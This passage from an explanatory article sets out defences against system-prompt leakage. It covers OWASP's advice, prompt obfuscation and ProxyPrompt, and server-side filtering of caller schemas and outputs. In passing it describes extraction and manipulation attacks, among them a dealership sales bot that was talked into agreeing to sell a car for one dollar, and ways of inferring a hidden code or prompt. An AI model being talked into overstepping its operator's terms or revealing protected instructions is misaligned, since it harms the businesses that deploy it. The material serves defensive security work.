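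In the original design, the assistant could also apply the discount itself. It doesn't need the code for that, because it can ask the server to discount an order and the server can add the code. But the server must then decide who qualifies. Otherwise a caller could talk the assistant into giving him the discount without ever learning the code. *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* describes a car dealership's sales bot that agreed in 2023 to sell a customer a new Chevrolet Tahoe for one dollar. The dealership's supplier withdrew the bot, although it had leaked no secret.

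### OWASP's advice and the commercial objection

This redesign follows *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, in which OWASP, the software-security foundation, advises developers not to treat a system prompt as a secret or use it as a security control. Under that advice, developers should not put the discount code in the prompt or rely on the prompt to decide who gets a discount.

OWASP's reasons include two covered earlier, that training a model to keep its prompt secret does not guarantee that it will, and that attackers can infer many of the rules from the application's behaviour. Its main argument is that the real problem is storing a password in the prompt, or relying on the model to enforce user permissions described there, rather than the leak itself. Checking permissions requires a deterministic program that people can audit.

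OWASP gives the example of a bank whose chatbot prompt states a transaction limit of $5,000 per day, and warns that an attacker who learns the limit could get around it. That could happen if only the chatbot enforced the limit. If the bank's server rejects transactions over the limit, customers can know the figure without harm, and most banks tell them their limits anyway. Where an agent's tasks need different levels of access, OWASP recommends several agents, each with only the permissions its task requires. The shop could give its public assistant no access to orders and use a second assistant for customers who have logged in.

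The 2026 edition of OWASP's list keeps this advice but widens the category. Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10* says the category is now called "hidden context exposure" and covers anything in the context that users are not supposed to see. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, an article produced in partnership with OWASP, says developers should assume that outsiders can discover this material, including tool descriptions. It also says they should not store credentials there or rely on it alone to control permissions. In OWASP's announcement (2026), the list's founder, Steve Wilson, says that security has to be designed on the assumption that AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, with enforceable controls on what the AI can access.

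Developers can accept all this and still object that a leak costs them money. Jawad and Brunel point to marketplaces where people sell well-written prompts, which lose their value if buyers can extract them for free. Alibaba and Baidu, which run two of the platforms that Yang and colleagues surveyed, classified the leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities.

OWASP's advice is about security, so it doesn't address this objection about copying. Copying matters more for some products than for others. Public collections on GitHub contain the system prompts of Cursor, Replit and more than 30 other AI products, but those prompts are only part of what customers pay for. Copying could do much more harm to a customised chatbot that consists of a rented model and three paragraphs of instructions. Its developer can't move the instructions to a server, because the model has to follow them.

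### Replacing the instructions with something unreadable

She can try to give the model a substitute that has the same effect as her instructions but doesn't reveal them. Pape, Mavali and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models*, look for such a substitute by optimisation. They start from a random prompt P′ and change it step by step to solve

minimise Σ ℓ(P, P′, u),

where P is the original prompt and the sum runs over a set of sample questions u. The loss ℓ measures how much the model's answers under P′ differ from its answers under P. One part of it penalises P′ for giving a low probability to the tokens in the original's answers. The other compares the two probability distributions as a whole.

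The method has two versions. In the first, P′ consists of ordinary tokens, and an algorithm repeatedly swaps some of them for others that lower the loss. The second works on embeddings, the lists of numbers into which a model first converts its tokens. The optimiser can adjust these numbers freely, until they no longer correspond to any token. The resulting soft prompt steers the model but has no exact written form that the model could repeat.

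A developer who rents her model can use only the first version, the string of odd tokens, because a soft prompt requires access to the model's embeddings. She would also need a copy of the model for the optimisation. The string's weakness as protection against copying is that a caller who extracts it can paste it into the same rented model and should get the same assistant, even though he can't understand or easily edit it.

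Pape and colleagues report good results for soft prompts, which produced answers consistently on a par with the original prompt's on eight measures of similarity. They then tried to recover the original prompt in three ways, one using only queries and two with full access to the model and the soft prompt. Only one of the full-access attacks recovered anything, and it found single words but no meaningful text. They acknowledge that nothing in the optimisation guarantees that P′ contains no information about P.

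The claim about quality has not held up as well. In Yang and colleagues' comparison of defences, prompt obfuscation was one of the two methods with learned vectors that made ordinary answers noticeably worse. This is plausibly because the loss only measures behaviour on the sample questions. If none of the shop's sample questions mentions a late delivery, P′ could lose the rule about passing complaints to a human and still get a perfect score.

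In *ProxyPrompt*, Zhuang, Nicolae and colleagues (2026) also replace the original prompt, with what they call a proxy. They require that the model perform the original task as well as before, and that the text an attacker extracts not let him reproduce the task or read anything sensitive. The second requirement addresses the weakness of copied tokens, since a competitor has little use for an extracted prompt that doesn't work.

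Zhuang and colleagues tested 264 combinations of model and system prompt. ProxyPrompt protected 250 of them (94.7%), while the next-best defence protected 113 (42.8%). They also report that the proxy preserves the usefulness of the original prompt. Yang and colleagues found that prompt obfuscation reduced quality, but they did not include ProxyPrompt in their comparison, so it can't show whether ProxyPrompt avoids that loss. Like the other measured rates, the 94.7% covers only the attacks the researchers tried.

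Both methods aim to leave the assistant's behaviour unchanged, so callers can still learn from that behaviour, and a substitute that works better shows them more accurately what the original does. They can reconstruct parts of the instructions from ordinary answers, or collect a few thousand answers and train their own model to imitate them.

For the same reason, a substitute is a poor way to hide the discount code. If the assistant needs the code's digits for some answers, the substitute has to preserve them, and a caller may be able to get them by asking for one of those answers.

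### What a caller may send and receive

For instructions that stay in the context, the developer can at least control the request settings that affect the model's output. If the developer's server builds each request and takes only the message from the caller, the caller can't choose a schema, force a tool call or supply the opening words of an answer.

A service used by other companies' programs may have to offer several formats. The safest way is to publish a list of approved schemas and let the caller choose one by name. That way, the developer writes every field name and description, tests her instructions with each schema, and gives every field a value that means "declined". Offering more schemas doesn't increase k, the number of outcomes in the counting bound, as long as no schema has more than k outcomes, because the caller already knows which one he chose.

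If callers must write their own schemas, the server should not forward them as they are. It can read each one and build a new schema from the parts it recognises:

- It accepts only a few simple types of field and rejects everything else, including values that the caller has fixed in advance.
- It discards descriptions and takes field names from an approved vocabulary, such as "price" or "delivery date", so the caller can't use either to give the model instructions.
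- It adds a way to decline to every field and caps the number of fields and options.
- It applies the same rules whatever the secret is. A server that rejected schemas containing 4831 would confirm the code to anyone who tried it.

These rules restore the model's ability to refuse and prevent anyone from using a schema to give it instructions. They don't limit what a free-text field can contain, and the model may still not refuse when it has the option.

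The server should be equally selective about what it sends back. It can forward the answer's text and drop the token probabilities, the model's reasoning, the tool requests and the provider's error details. A caller can still infer the prompt without the probabilities, but needs many more answers to do so, and a limit on the number of calls may stop the attempt.
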